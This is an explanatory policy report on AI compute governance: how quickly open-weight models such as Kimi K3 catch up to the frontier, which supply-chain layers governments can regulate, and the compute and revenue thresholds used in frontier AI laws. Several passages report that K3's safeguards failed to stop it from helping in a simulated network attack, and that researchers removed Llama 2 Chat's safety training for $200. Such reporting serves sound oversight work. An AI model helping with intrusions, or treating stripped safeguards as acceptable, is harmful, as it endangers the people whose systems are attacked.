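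Total spending only roughly approximates the cost of one model, but comparisons of individual models show a similar pattern. By Epoch AI's estimates, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the training compute, although the compute estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

Some of the difference comes from copying ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several other developers released their own within months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 seven months after its release, despite limited public information. But Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Leaders can copy too, and a follower that learns a new method still has to run the training, which may take three months.

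Distillation favours the follower more clearly, since only the follower has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI cites a test of smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 per cent on a mathematics test, against 97 per cent for R1, and 62 per cent on difficult science questions, against 72 per cent. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent in mathematics but only 34 per cent in science. Distillation seems to transfer a narrow skill more easily than broad ability.

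Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several times over, though probably not tenfold. If this one-off saving divides the cost by five, the ratio of cost to budget in the formula falls from 10 to 2. At r = 3.6, the wait then shrinks from 1.8 years to about six and a half months, which is close to the measured lag. The factor of five is only an illustration, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that cheap training and distillation together could account for most of what Epoch and AISI observed.

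Frontier developers can prevent followers from distilling their strongest models by keeping those models to themselves or to selected customers. Epoch adds that followers who do distil probably still need to train their models by trial and error for them to reason well across many kinds of task.

An actor with $10 million can skip all of this and wait for a richer firm to publish a model:

wait = the shorter of ln(C/B) ÷ ln(r) and the time until a comparable open-weight release.

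At r = 3, that actor would take 4.2 years to train its own model, whereas open-weight releases have recently followed the frontier within four to eight months. Running a large model still requires powerful hardware, but the advantage of having it also fades. Epoch AI's collection lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

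### The case of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its parameters on 27 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, the programming of what a website's visitors see. The evaluator Arena also ranked K3 above Claude Opus 4.8 for general text. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June, and K3 cost 40 per cent less.

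K3 compared much less favourably with American models in tests of hacking ability. CAISI (2026) and AISI published a joint assessment a week after the launch. One test used 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, K3 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models achieved the most severe kind of exploit, which gives an attacker full control of the target, in 20 of the 41 cases, while K3 achieved it in none.

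In the 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping. CAISI gives K3's overall cyber score a wider margin of error than other models' scores because the estimate is based only on the Chrome test.

The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence* reported that Anthropic and US officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5. White House officials also alleged that Moonshot trained K3 on restricted Nvidia chips, and the company had not publicly responded when Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* appeared. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in hacking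 and mathematics, despite its high scores on popular benchmarks, could be a sign of distillation, though preparing a model for those benchmarks would produce the same pattern. Fable 5 had been out for less than seven weeks when K3 launched, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable's outputs could probably have shaped only the last stages of training.

K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, and Digital Trends puts the files at roughly 1.4 terabytes. Just holding them in memory would take at least eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes each. That keeps out hobbyists, but a medium-sized company or a well-organised criminal group could rent the hardware. Moonshot's licence requires businesses that host models for others and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.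 This gives Moonshot some control over legitimate firms but very little over a criminal who has already downloaded the files.

Moonshot's decision to publish determined when outsiders got K3. The company said it published because a technology as far-reaching as artificial general intelligence needs a broad, open ecosystem, according to *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*, a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Epoch AI notes that other firms have changed their positions on openness, with the Chinese company Baidu giving up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success and Meta becoming less enthusiastic about open ones. The lag before outsiders get a capability could therefore lengthen abruptly if a few well-funded developers stopped publishing, even if training costs kept falling at the same rate.

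### A lasting frontier and expiring control

When Moonshot released K3, American developers were still well ahead in the hardest kinds of hacking. But anyone with the right hardware could now download a model that, given initial access to a network, could attack what AISI called "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems". A few developers can stay ahead at the frontier for years while losing control over any given capability, as in the scoring example, where the leader stayed 20 points ahead while the small firm gained the ability to break into networks.

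A government can therefore still learn about new capabilities before others have them by supervising a short list of firms, but it needs a different plan to keep a particular capability scarce. By late October 2026, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Supervising the leading American developers would not have prevented this, because the model came from Z.ai and its parameters were already public. A legal trigger fixed at today's training compute will also miss more models with the same capability as training them takes less compute.

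The time available for preparing defences is the lead time, the interval between a capability's first appearance at a frontier developer and its wide availability. It is longer than the measured lag, which starts when the closed model becomes public. If a developer keeps a model in-house for three months and a comparable open-weight model follows six months after release, the lead time is nine months. A government that first hears of the capability on release day has six months left to prepare.

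## Choosing where to act: chipmakers, cloud providers or AI developers

A government that wants early warning of a dangerous capability, or wants to delay its spread, has to decide which companies to regulate. Several industries contribute to a frontier model. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that print circuits on silicon. A foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, uses those machines to manufacture chips that another company, usually Nvidia, has designed. Cloud providers install the chips in data centres and rent them out, and developers train models on them. A government could regulate companies at any of these layers, but they differ greatly in what they can see and stop.

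### Why computing power is easier to govern than data or ideas

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons for governing AI through its hardware. The first is that the hardware is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and in 2023 only about 140 data centres worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts. Satellite images can show where such a building is, but not whether the computers inside are training a model or storing files.

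Hardware is also excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Algorithms are harder to control because anyone can copy a published one for almost nothing. The US government, for example, tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Sastry and colleagues call compute quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, whereas there is no good unit for a research team's talent. The last property is a concentrated supply chain, with one to three suppliers at several steps. It is probably the least likely of the four to last, because a rival can eventually build a factory, while chips will always be countable.

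A trained model is much harder to govern than the chips used to train it. Sastry and colleagues rate models low on detectability and quantifiability because a copy fits on a few disks and runs on a small fraction of the hardware used for training. They therefore want governments to act during development as well as after release.

The uses of control over computing power include visibility and allocation. Visibility means knowing who is building what, for example through an international registry in which sellers report every transfer of an AI chip. Allocation means directing computing power towards some projects or countries and away from others. A government can subsidise it for research on cyber-defence, or deny it to a rival through export controls.

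Enforcement means using control over computing power to make developers obey rules. The simplest method is to cut off a firm's access if it breaks them. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that can communicate only in small groups, chips that stop working when a digital licence expires, and training runs that start only after several parties approve them, as with the locks on some nuclear weapons. They call these technical methods highly speculative and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

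### Lithography machines and chip fabrication

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of leading-edge logic chips, the kind that perform calculations, according to *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, an essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. That estimate dates from about 2025. Sastry and colleagues give a similar one for 2020, when Samsung made most of the rest.

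The Netherlands and Taiwan have direct jurisdiction over these two companies. The United States also claims authority over many foreign goods made with American technology. A December 2024 rule extended that claim to more chipmaking equipment, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains. The rule also added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to an AI processor.

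ASML's engineers maintain the machines it has sold, so the company knows a lot about where they are. It can refuse to sell or service a machine. But the same machine can print chips for phones and for data centres, so ASML can't tell what its customers' chips will be used for. TSMC can tell more, because it receives the design and knows who ordered the chips.

US regulators have tried to use what foundries know. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test finished chips. The bureau, part of the US Commerce Department, presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau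 removed two ways of showing this in November 2026 for designers based in China or various other countries, or owned by companies there. These designers now generally need approval.

Withholding machines works slowly, because factories that already have them keep producing. But the effect lasts, since EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Refusing to maintain installed machines would work sooner. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would originally have banned maintenance of some equipment in China. The later version would instead require companies to get American permission, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

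The bill requires American officials to negotiate with allies first and then to impose the controls abroad anyway. Much of the cost would fall on companies outside the United States, such as Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands, which expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore have a reason to resist the controls, one that Washington does not share.

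### Chip design and four years of export controls

IAPS estimates that Nvidia has between 80 and 95 per cent of the AI chip market. Its main competitor in chip design is Google, which rents out its chips instead of selling them. Both companies are American, so the US government alone can restrict most of the world's supply of AI chips.

Nvidia knows its direct customers, but it may not know who uses a chip after it is resold or rented out. It can refuse new orders, but chips it has already sold keep working. Suppose a Chinese developer owns 100,000 chips and planned to buy another 100,000 every year. Under a complete ban, it would still have its first 100,000, which is half of what it would otherwise have had after one year and a quarter after three.

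In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to make its own, and it tightened these controls a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

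Policy on sales to China changed direction too. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a powerful chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell series. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of how fast American policy can change than of what large sales would do for Chinese AI.

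The most prominent case of suspected diversion involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer that faced allegations of helping to provide restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed for months, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, it added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to those firms.

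Neither the case against Megaspeed nor the allegation about the chips behind Kimi K3 has been established in court, and two cases aren't enough to estimate how many chips have reached China overall. But they do show the weakness of a control that depends on what a seller knows about its customer's customers.

Congress spent much of 2026 trying to tighten the controls. In July, lawmakers moved to add the MATCH Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act and the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The push gained momentum in November, when Nvidia reinstated Huang eleven days after he had resigned in a scandal involving a former Megaspeed executive.

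As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act was a check on the executive branch that gave Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). According to Eastland, by early December it had become a bill that would ban sales of Blackwell-quality chips to China for at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a November draft with a permanent ban. The leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three measures in the defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed the bill.

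The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or monitor inventory. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia then announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its software, which can locate processors for government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, although software that works with a cooperative customer may not work against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

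### Do the controls build up China's chip industry?

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying China chips would strengthen its incentive to build a supply chain without American involvement. If China succeeded, the United States would lose the leverage that made the controls possible.

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, describes a precedent from satellite exports. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites with no American parts. He voted for that law and thinks the same is happening with AI chips, citing Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

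Huawei's growth is evidence that substitutes are arriving, but it doesn't show how much the controls contributed to that growth. Demand for AI chips was rising everywhere, and China already had reasons before 2022 to want its own suppliers. Shipment figures also don't measure quality, so 572,000 Huawei chips may provide much less computing power than the same number of Nvidia chips.

IAPS quotes a related argument from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, that chip scarcity helps China by forcing its developers to become efficient. IAPS replies that a country that gained from having fewer chips would discourage imports, whereas governments are making deals to get more. This is a good reply to Villasenor, but it doesn't answer the satellite argument, because a shortage can hurt Chinese developers now and still strengthen Huawei in the long run.

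When Washington blocks Nvidia's sales to China, Chinese buyers turn to Huawei, but when it blocks sales of chipmaking equipment, Huawei has more trouble filling their orders. A government that restricts chips but not equipment gives its rival's chip industry more customers while still letting it buy the equipment it needs to supply them. The case for the MATCH Act is therefore probably stronger while chip restrictions are in force, provided that the Dutch and Japanese governments cooperate.

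### Cloud providers and the customers they know

Outside China, most data centres that can train large models belong to a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three are also among the five largest owners of AI compute. IAPS estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. A provider is subject to the laws of both the country where it has its headquarters and the country where its data centre is located.

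A cloud provider bills by the hour, so it knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. It can also see how the chips are connected and how much data flows in and out. A model that serves customers produces constant internet traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby. The provider can therefore tell when a customer is probably training a large model, but it can't tell what the model can do, because the chips receive only very simple instructions.

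A cloud provider can refuse service more flexibly than any other company in the supply chain. It can cut off one customer within hours without affecting the others, and restore access just as quickly. The customer bears most of the cost of a shutdown. Identity checks cost the provider money and intrude on customers' privacy.

The main American attempt to use this knowledge was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large computing clusters and share the results of safety tests. It also directed the Commerce Department to set "know your customer" rules, like those for banks, for foreigners who rent enough computing power to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

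Customer checks returned in November 2026 as part of export policy. They are meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

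The data centre's operator also needs authorisation if it later uses its existing chips to serve such customers. If an operator won't or can't say who its customers are, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The bureau also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempted American companies whose suppliers file monthly reports.

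The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch. Sastry and colleagues assume that a training run uses 30 per cent of an H100's top speed of 990 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 750 chips would take about ten months to complete a run of the size Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5, and about 14 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies do modest work abroad but leaves them almost no room to train a new frontier model there.

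The rule may not survive a legal challenge intact. The bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. It had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have explicitly given it power over such rentals. The House passed the bill, but it has not become law. WilmerHale therefore considers it unclear whether the bureau has authority for everything in the rule.

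Countries that host data centres can impose their own requirements. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. A small state with many data centres could learn more about Chinese developers this way than by asking the Chinese government.

### What only the developer can see and change

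Unlike their suppliers, frontier developers choose the training data, decide what training rewards and test the model during training. If a half-trained model proves good at breaking into networks, the developer can stop training, change the data or train the model to refuse such requests, whereas a cloud provider could only turn off the machines.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven tasks for which only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. They include checking training data for security problems, making safeguards hard to bypass, monitoring users for illicit requests and giving the government models to test before release. A government that wants any of these done has to deal with developers, even if it controls many chips.

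The developer can act almost immediately, by pausing a run, delaying a release or closing an account. But it bears most of the cost in lost sales and has an interest in reporting good news. It also loses most of this control over an open-weight model once it publishes the weights. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200.

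### Finding out about a training run before it ends

Suppose a regulator wants to know about every run of 10²⁶ FLOP in time to intervene. A developer that plans to finish in 90 days needs about 43,000 H100 chips, again running at 30 per cent of their top speed. The chips would draw about 55 megawatts, excluding cooling, and cost about $520 million to rent at the price Sastry and colleagues used in 2024.

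ASML knows nothing about this run, since it may have sold the machines involved years earlier. TSMC knows it made a large batch of chips for Nvidia. Nvidia knows it sold 43,000 of them to a cloud company and, with tracking software, may know which building they are in. None of the three can tell whether the chips are being used to train one enormous model or to answer questions from millions of people.

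The cloud provider knew about the reservation before the run began. After a week, with more than 90 per cent of the run still to come, it has recorded over seven million chip-hours for one customer and little outside traffic. Contracts and trade secrecy usually protect a customer's work, so the provider may not be free to tell the regulator unless a law requires it to. Executive Order 14110 would have required the provider to report a foreign customer's run, but it made the developer responsible for reporting an American one. The November 2026 rule requires a provider abroad to find out whether its customer has a Chinese parent, but it creates no general duty to report American training runs.

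The developer is the first to know about a training run and knows the most about it, including its purpose and early test results. It can lawfully disclose its own plans at any time, but it may prefer not to because they would be valuable to rivals. The law therefore needs to require disclosure, and the regulator needs some way to verify what the developer reports.

When a developer rents computing power, a regulator can check the developer's reports against the cloud provider's records. If the developer reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and the provider's bills imply ten times as much, the regulator would know to investigate the developer. If a developer rents from several providers, as OpenAI does, the regulator would also have to add up their reports, since each provider might see only a third of the run.

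A company with its own chips and data centres, such as Google, has no independent cloud provider that could report on its training runs. Google's cloud division could report on its AI laboratory, but both answer to the same management. Outside the company, TSMC knows roughly how many chips it made for Google and the electricity supplier knows how much power the site draws, but neither knows when a training run starts.

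The regulator can still calculate an upper limit on unreported computing. If TSMC reports 100,000 chips and Google's logs account for the work of 60,000, the other 40,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three months, assuming they are about as fast as an H100. The regulator would then need to ask what those 40,000 chips are doing before that time is up. Sastry and colleagues suggest that chips could keep tamper-resistant logs that prove how much computing a run used without revealing the model. This would help most with companies like Google, but the technology still needs research.

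### Privacy, entrenchment and erosion

Sastry and colleagues devote much of their paper to what could go wrong. Records of computing use can reveal private information about people and companies. A regulator that collected these records from every frontier developer would hold a database especially attractive to spies, and an employee who left the regulator for a developer could take valuable secrets along. Leaked details of training runs could even help rivals catch up, which would defeat the purpose of collecting them.

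A rule for large computing clusters can leave the privacy of ordinary computer users intact, because data centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. Protecting AI developers' secrets is harder, because the regulator wants the information that developers most want to hide.

Sastry and colleagues also worry about entrenchment, because governments may abuse their powers over compute and large companies may try to use those powers for their own ends. Fixed thresholds can also entrench large companies commercially. As ordinary companies use more computing power, a duty written for five giants may come to cover hundreds of firms that can't afford lawyers as easily. Sastry and colleagues want governments to review thresholds at least once a year and to reserve compute controls for harms so large that punishment afterwards would be useless.

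The controls also weaken as training becomes cheaper and easier to spread over many sites. Ball expects any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year. At that pace, a capability that costs $1 billion today would cost $10 million in two years, when a factory denied EUV machines today would not yet have fallen far behind. Because biological models may need little computing power, Executive Order 14110 set their reporting threshold at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold.

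Because of these differences, the best layer to act on depends on the government's aim. Controls on chipmaking machines and chips suit a government that wants to limit a rival state's total computing power over many years and can keep its allies cooperating. A government that wants early warning does better to require reports from both cloud providers and developers and compare them. To make a model safer, a government has to regulate the developer, keeping in reserve the threat of cutting off its chips or cloud access.

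| Layer | Firms and shares | States with jurisdiction | What the firm can observe | What it can refuse or stop | How fast it works | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | ASML, all EUV machines | Netherlands; United States through its rules on foreign goods | Location of machines it services | Sales and maintenance | Years; sooner for maintenance | Equipment makers and their home countries |
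| Fabrication | TSMC, about 90% of leading-edge logic chips | Taiwan; United States through the same rules | Designs, customers and number of chips | Orders | Months | Foundries and chip designers |
| Chip design | Nvidia, 80–95% of AI chips | United States | Direct buyers; location if chips are tracked | New sales | Months to years, as rivals' existing chips age | Nvidia, AMD and their customers |
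| Cloud computing | Five owners with 71% of AI compute, including Meta's own use | United States, China and host states | Customer, chip-hours, connections and traffic | One customer's access | Hours | Providers and the customers they check |
| Model development | Five to nine in the United States, about sixteen worldwide | United States, China and France | Data, methods, test results and behaviour | Training, release and user accounts | Hours, until the weights are public | Developers and their users |

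## Writing rules that cover only the largest developers

A law that puts duties on frontier developers has to define those developers by something a court can check, such as training compute or revenue. If legislators set this trigger too low, a regulator with a few dozen inspectors has to supervise hundreds of firms. If they set it too high, or measure the wrong thing, a firm can build a dangerous model without any obligation to the regulator.

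### The triggers in force and under debate

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. The provider must then assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this class because of its capabilities. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects the compute threshold to matter more than its status as a presumption suggests, because it gives an office with few staff a clear line to apply.

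California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million worth of compute to train. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that legislators added the cost condition because critics expected cheaper compute to bring ordinary models under the law. Developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid outcomes such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sought damages from developers that didn't comply.

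The state's 2025 law, SB 53, replaced training cost with revenue. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, which covers later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as well as the original run, according to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack. Every developer above that threshold must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose annual revenue, including its affiliates', exceeds $500 million counts as "large" and has further duties, according to JD Supra. The main one is to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act, uses the same two figures, according to bill text from the New York State Senate. Illinois has a closely related law, SB 315.

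In these laws, a training-cost condition excludes models that were cheap to build, while a revenue condition exempts firms that can't afford much paperwork, however powerful their models are.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, adds a spending threshold. Any developer with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer would count as "large" if it also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. Large developers would also have to register, publish a risk framework and hire an outside auditor every year. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

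The auditor checks whether a large developer follows its own framework. Very large developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and to report at least every six months. The bill treats safeguards as good enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Breaking these rules could cost a developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

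### Why training compute is a weaker proxy than it was

No research has found that models become dangerous at 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that most of the bill's supporters defended the figure as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. In the month of the bill's veto, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

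Reasoning models also improve when they use more compute while answering. This is called inference compute, and a trigger based on training compute does not count it. An OpenAI researcher claimed in 2024 that reasoning was equivalent to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. The true gain surely varies by task, but even a tenfold gain would let a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP do work that legislators expected only from one trained with 10²⁶.

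Later models support this criticism. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which slightly outscored Grok 4 on Epoch's capabilities index, falls below even the European threshold.

Caputo traces the problem to the assumption that capability comes mainly from pre-training. In early 2025, leading models learned from about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words), out of an estimated world stock of 300 trillion, and developers were reportedly disappointed by their largest training runs. Caputo argues that if developers make progress by means other than pre-training, more firms may reach the frontier, and a regulator can no longer assume it knows them all. The European law also refers to "models", although a system that combines several models and tools may be riskier than any of its parts.

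Caputo therefore wants regulators to monitor data, inference compute and new algorithms too. This would give a fuller picture, but all three are harder to count than chips in a data centre. A new algorithm may be a few lines of code that the developer never publishes.

Even training compute is getting harder to count. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to generate practice problems with an existing model and 8 × 10²⁵ to train a new model on them. The new model passes California's threshold only if the compute for the practice problems counts, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs, models that keep learning after release, and models designed by another AI system. A legislature can answer each question, but two states may answer differently, and a developer near the threshold can arrange its work to stay below it.

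### Regulating the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply rules to companies based on characteristics such as their spending. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and they take no position on what the rules should require, which could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face.

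Their main argument is that some risks come from the way a firm operates. A developer may guard a new algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may also create a danger by combining models, such as one that is good at acting on its own but knows nothing dangerous about biology and a weaker one that has that knowledge. If a rule had regulators examine each model separately, they could approve both, even though the developer was using them together.

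For regulation, a frontier developer seems closer to a bank than to a drug company, since it keeps changing its models, safeguards and internal uses after release. Regulators approve drugs individually because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Much of financial regulation applies to the institution instead, because a bank's failures can quickly make a safe financial product risky.

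Covering the firm also removes the need to define a "new model". Developers constantly adjust models and the software around them, so a law that requires a safety report for each new model has to specify how large a change makes a model new. A covered firm could instead report at fixed intervals on any major new capability it has found, and report major decisions in between.

A high spending threshold exempts small companies without making them calculate their training compute, and it keeps the regulator's list of covered companies short. This partly answers the complaint that safety laws protect incumbents. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast this approach with rules on how people use AI. Texas's HB 1709, a 2025 bill, would have required risk plans from companies that used AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and insurance. They read the bill as possibly requiring a plan even from an employer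 that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decided who saw the advertisement.

A company could try to avoid a spending trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries. But courts and bank regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one, and the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together. With so few possible frontier developers, this would also be hard to hide.

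The stronger objection is that dangerous models may come from firms that spend less. A $1 billion trigger based on compute spending would not have covered Anthropic in 2023, when it spent less than half that amount. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. They suggest strengthening critical infrastructure against misuse, and argue that the leading firms would need special rules in any case.

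### Why compute still makes a good first filter

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended judging a threshold by when a developer can know it applies, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Among cost-based measures, it considered compute the most attractive, but it advised combining compute with other measures for most purposes.

Compute can be measured early, and it is easy to verify when a developer rents its chips. Revenue is easy to verify from audited accounts, but a laboratory may build a frontier model before it has anything to sell. A firm knows its research budget in advance, but an outsider can't easily tell how much of a private company's payroll went to general-purpose AI.

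A trigger based directly on dangerous capabilities would measure what legislators care about, but someone has to test the model first. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would also discourage testing, since a developer that doesn't test for a dangerous capability won't learn that the law applies.

Compute is therefore more useful for deciding whom to question than for deciding which models are safe. A regulator could ask every developer above 10²⁵ FLOP for a short report and reserve audits for those whose test results, spending or number of users raise concerns. The developer of a large model that turned out to be harmless would have to write only a few pages. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves accept a law that is triggered by compute and places duties on the whole firm as a sensible intermediate step.

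### Three invented firms

Alder has a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and annual revenue of $20 billion. Its research budget has been $6 billion a year for three years. Birch trained its best model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It earns $50 million a year and spends $1.2 billion on research. Cedar used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a small model on the outputs of a much stronger one, and its total budget is $15 million. All three do business in Europe, California and New York.

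| Trigger | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ FLOP | Covered | Covered | Missed, unless the Commission acts on capability |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million of compute | Covered | Missed | Missed |
| SB 53 and New York: 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties above $500 million revenue | Covered, upper tier | Missed | Missed |
| FRONTIER Act: 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties by revenue and spending | Covered, top tier | Missed | Missed |
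| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: $1 billion a year on research | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| Their hybrid: 10²⁶ FLOP or $100 million of compute | Covered | Depends on the price of compute | Missed |

Every trigger covers Alder, so the choice matters only for the other two firms. Whether the hybrid covers Birch depends on the rental price of chips. Birch's run took about 28 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s working at 30 per cent of their top speed. The earlier estimate of $520 million for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP used a 2024 rental price. At that price, Birch's run costs about $156 million, and Birch is covered. At $3 an hour, the same run costs $84 million, and Birch is not covered.

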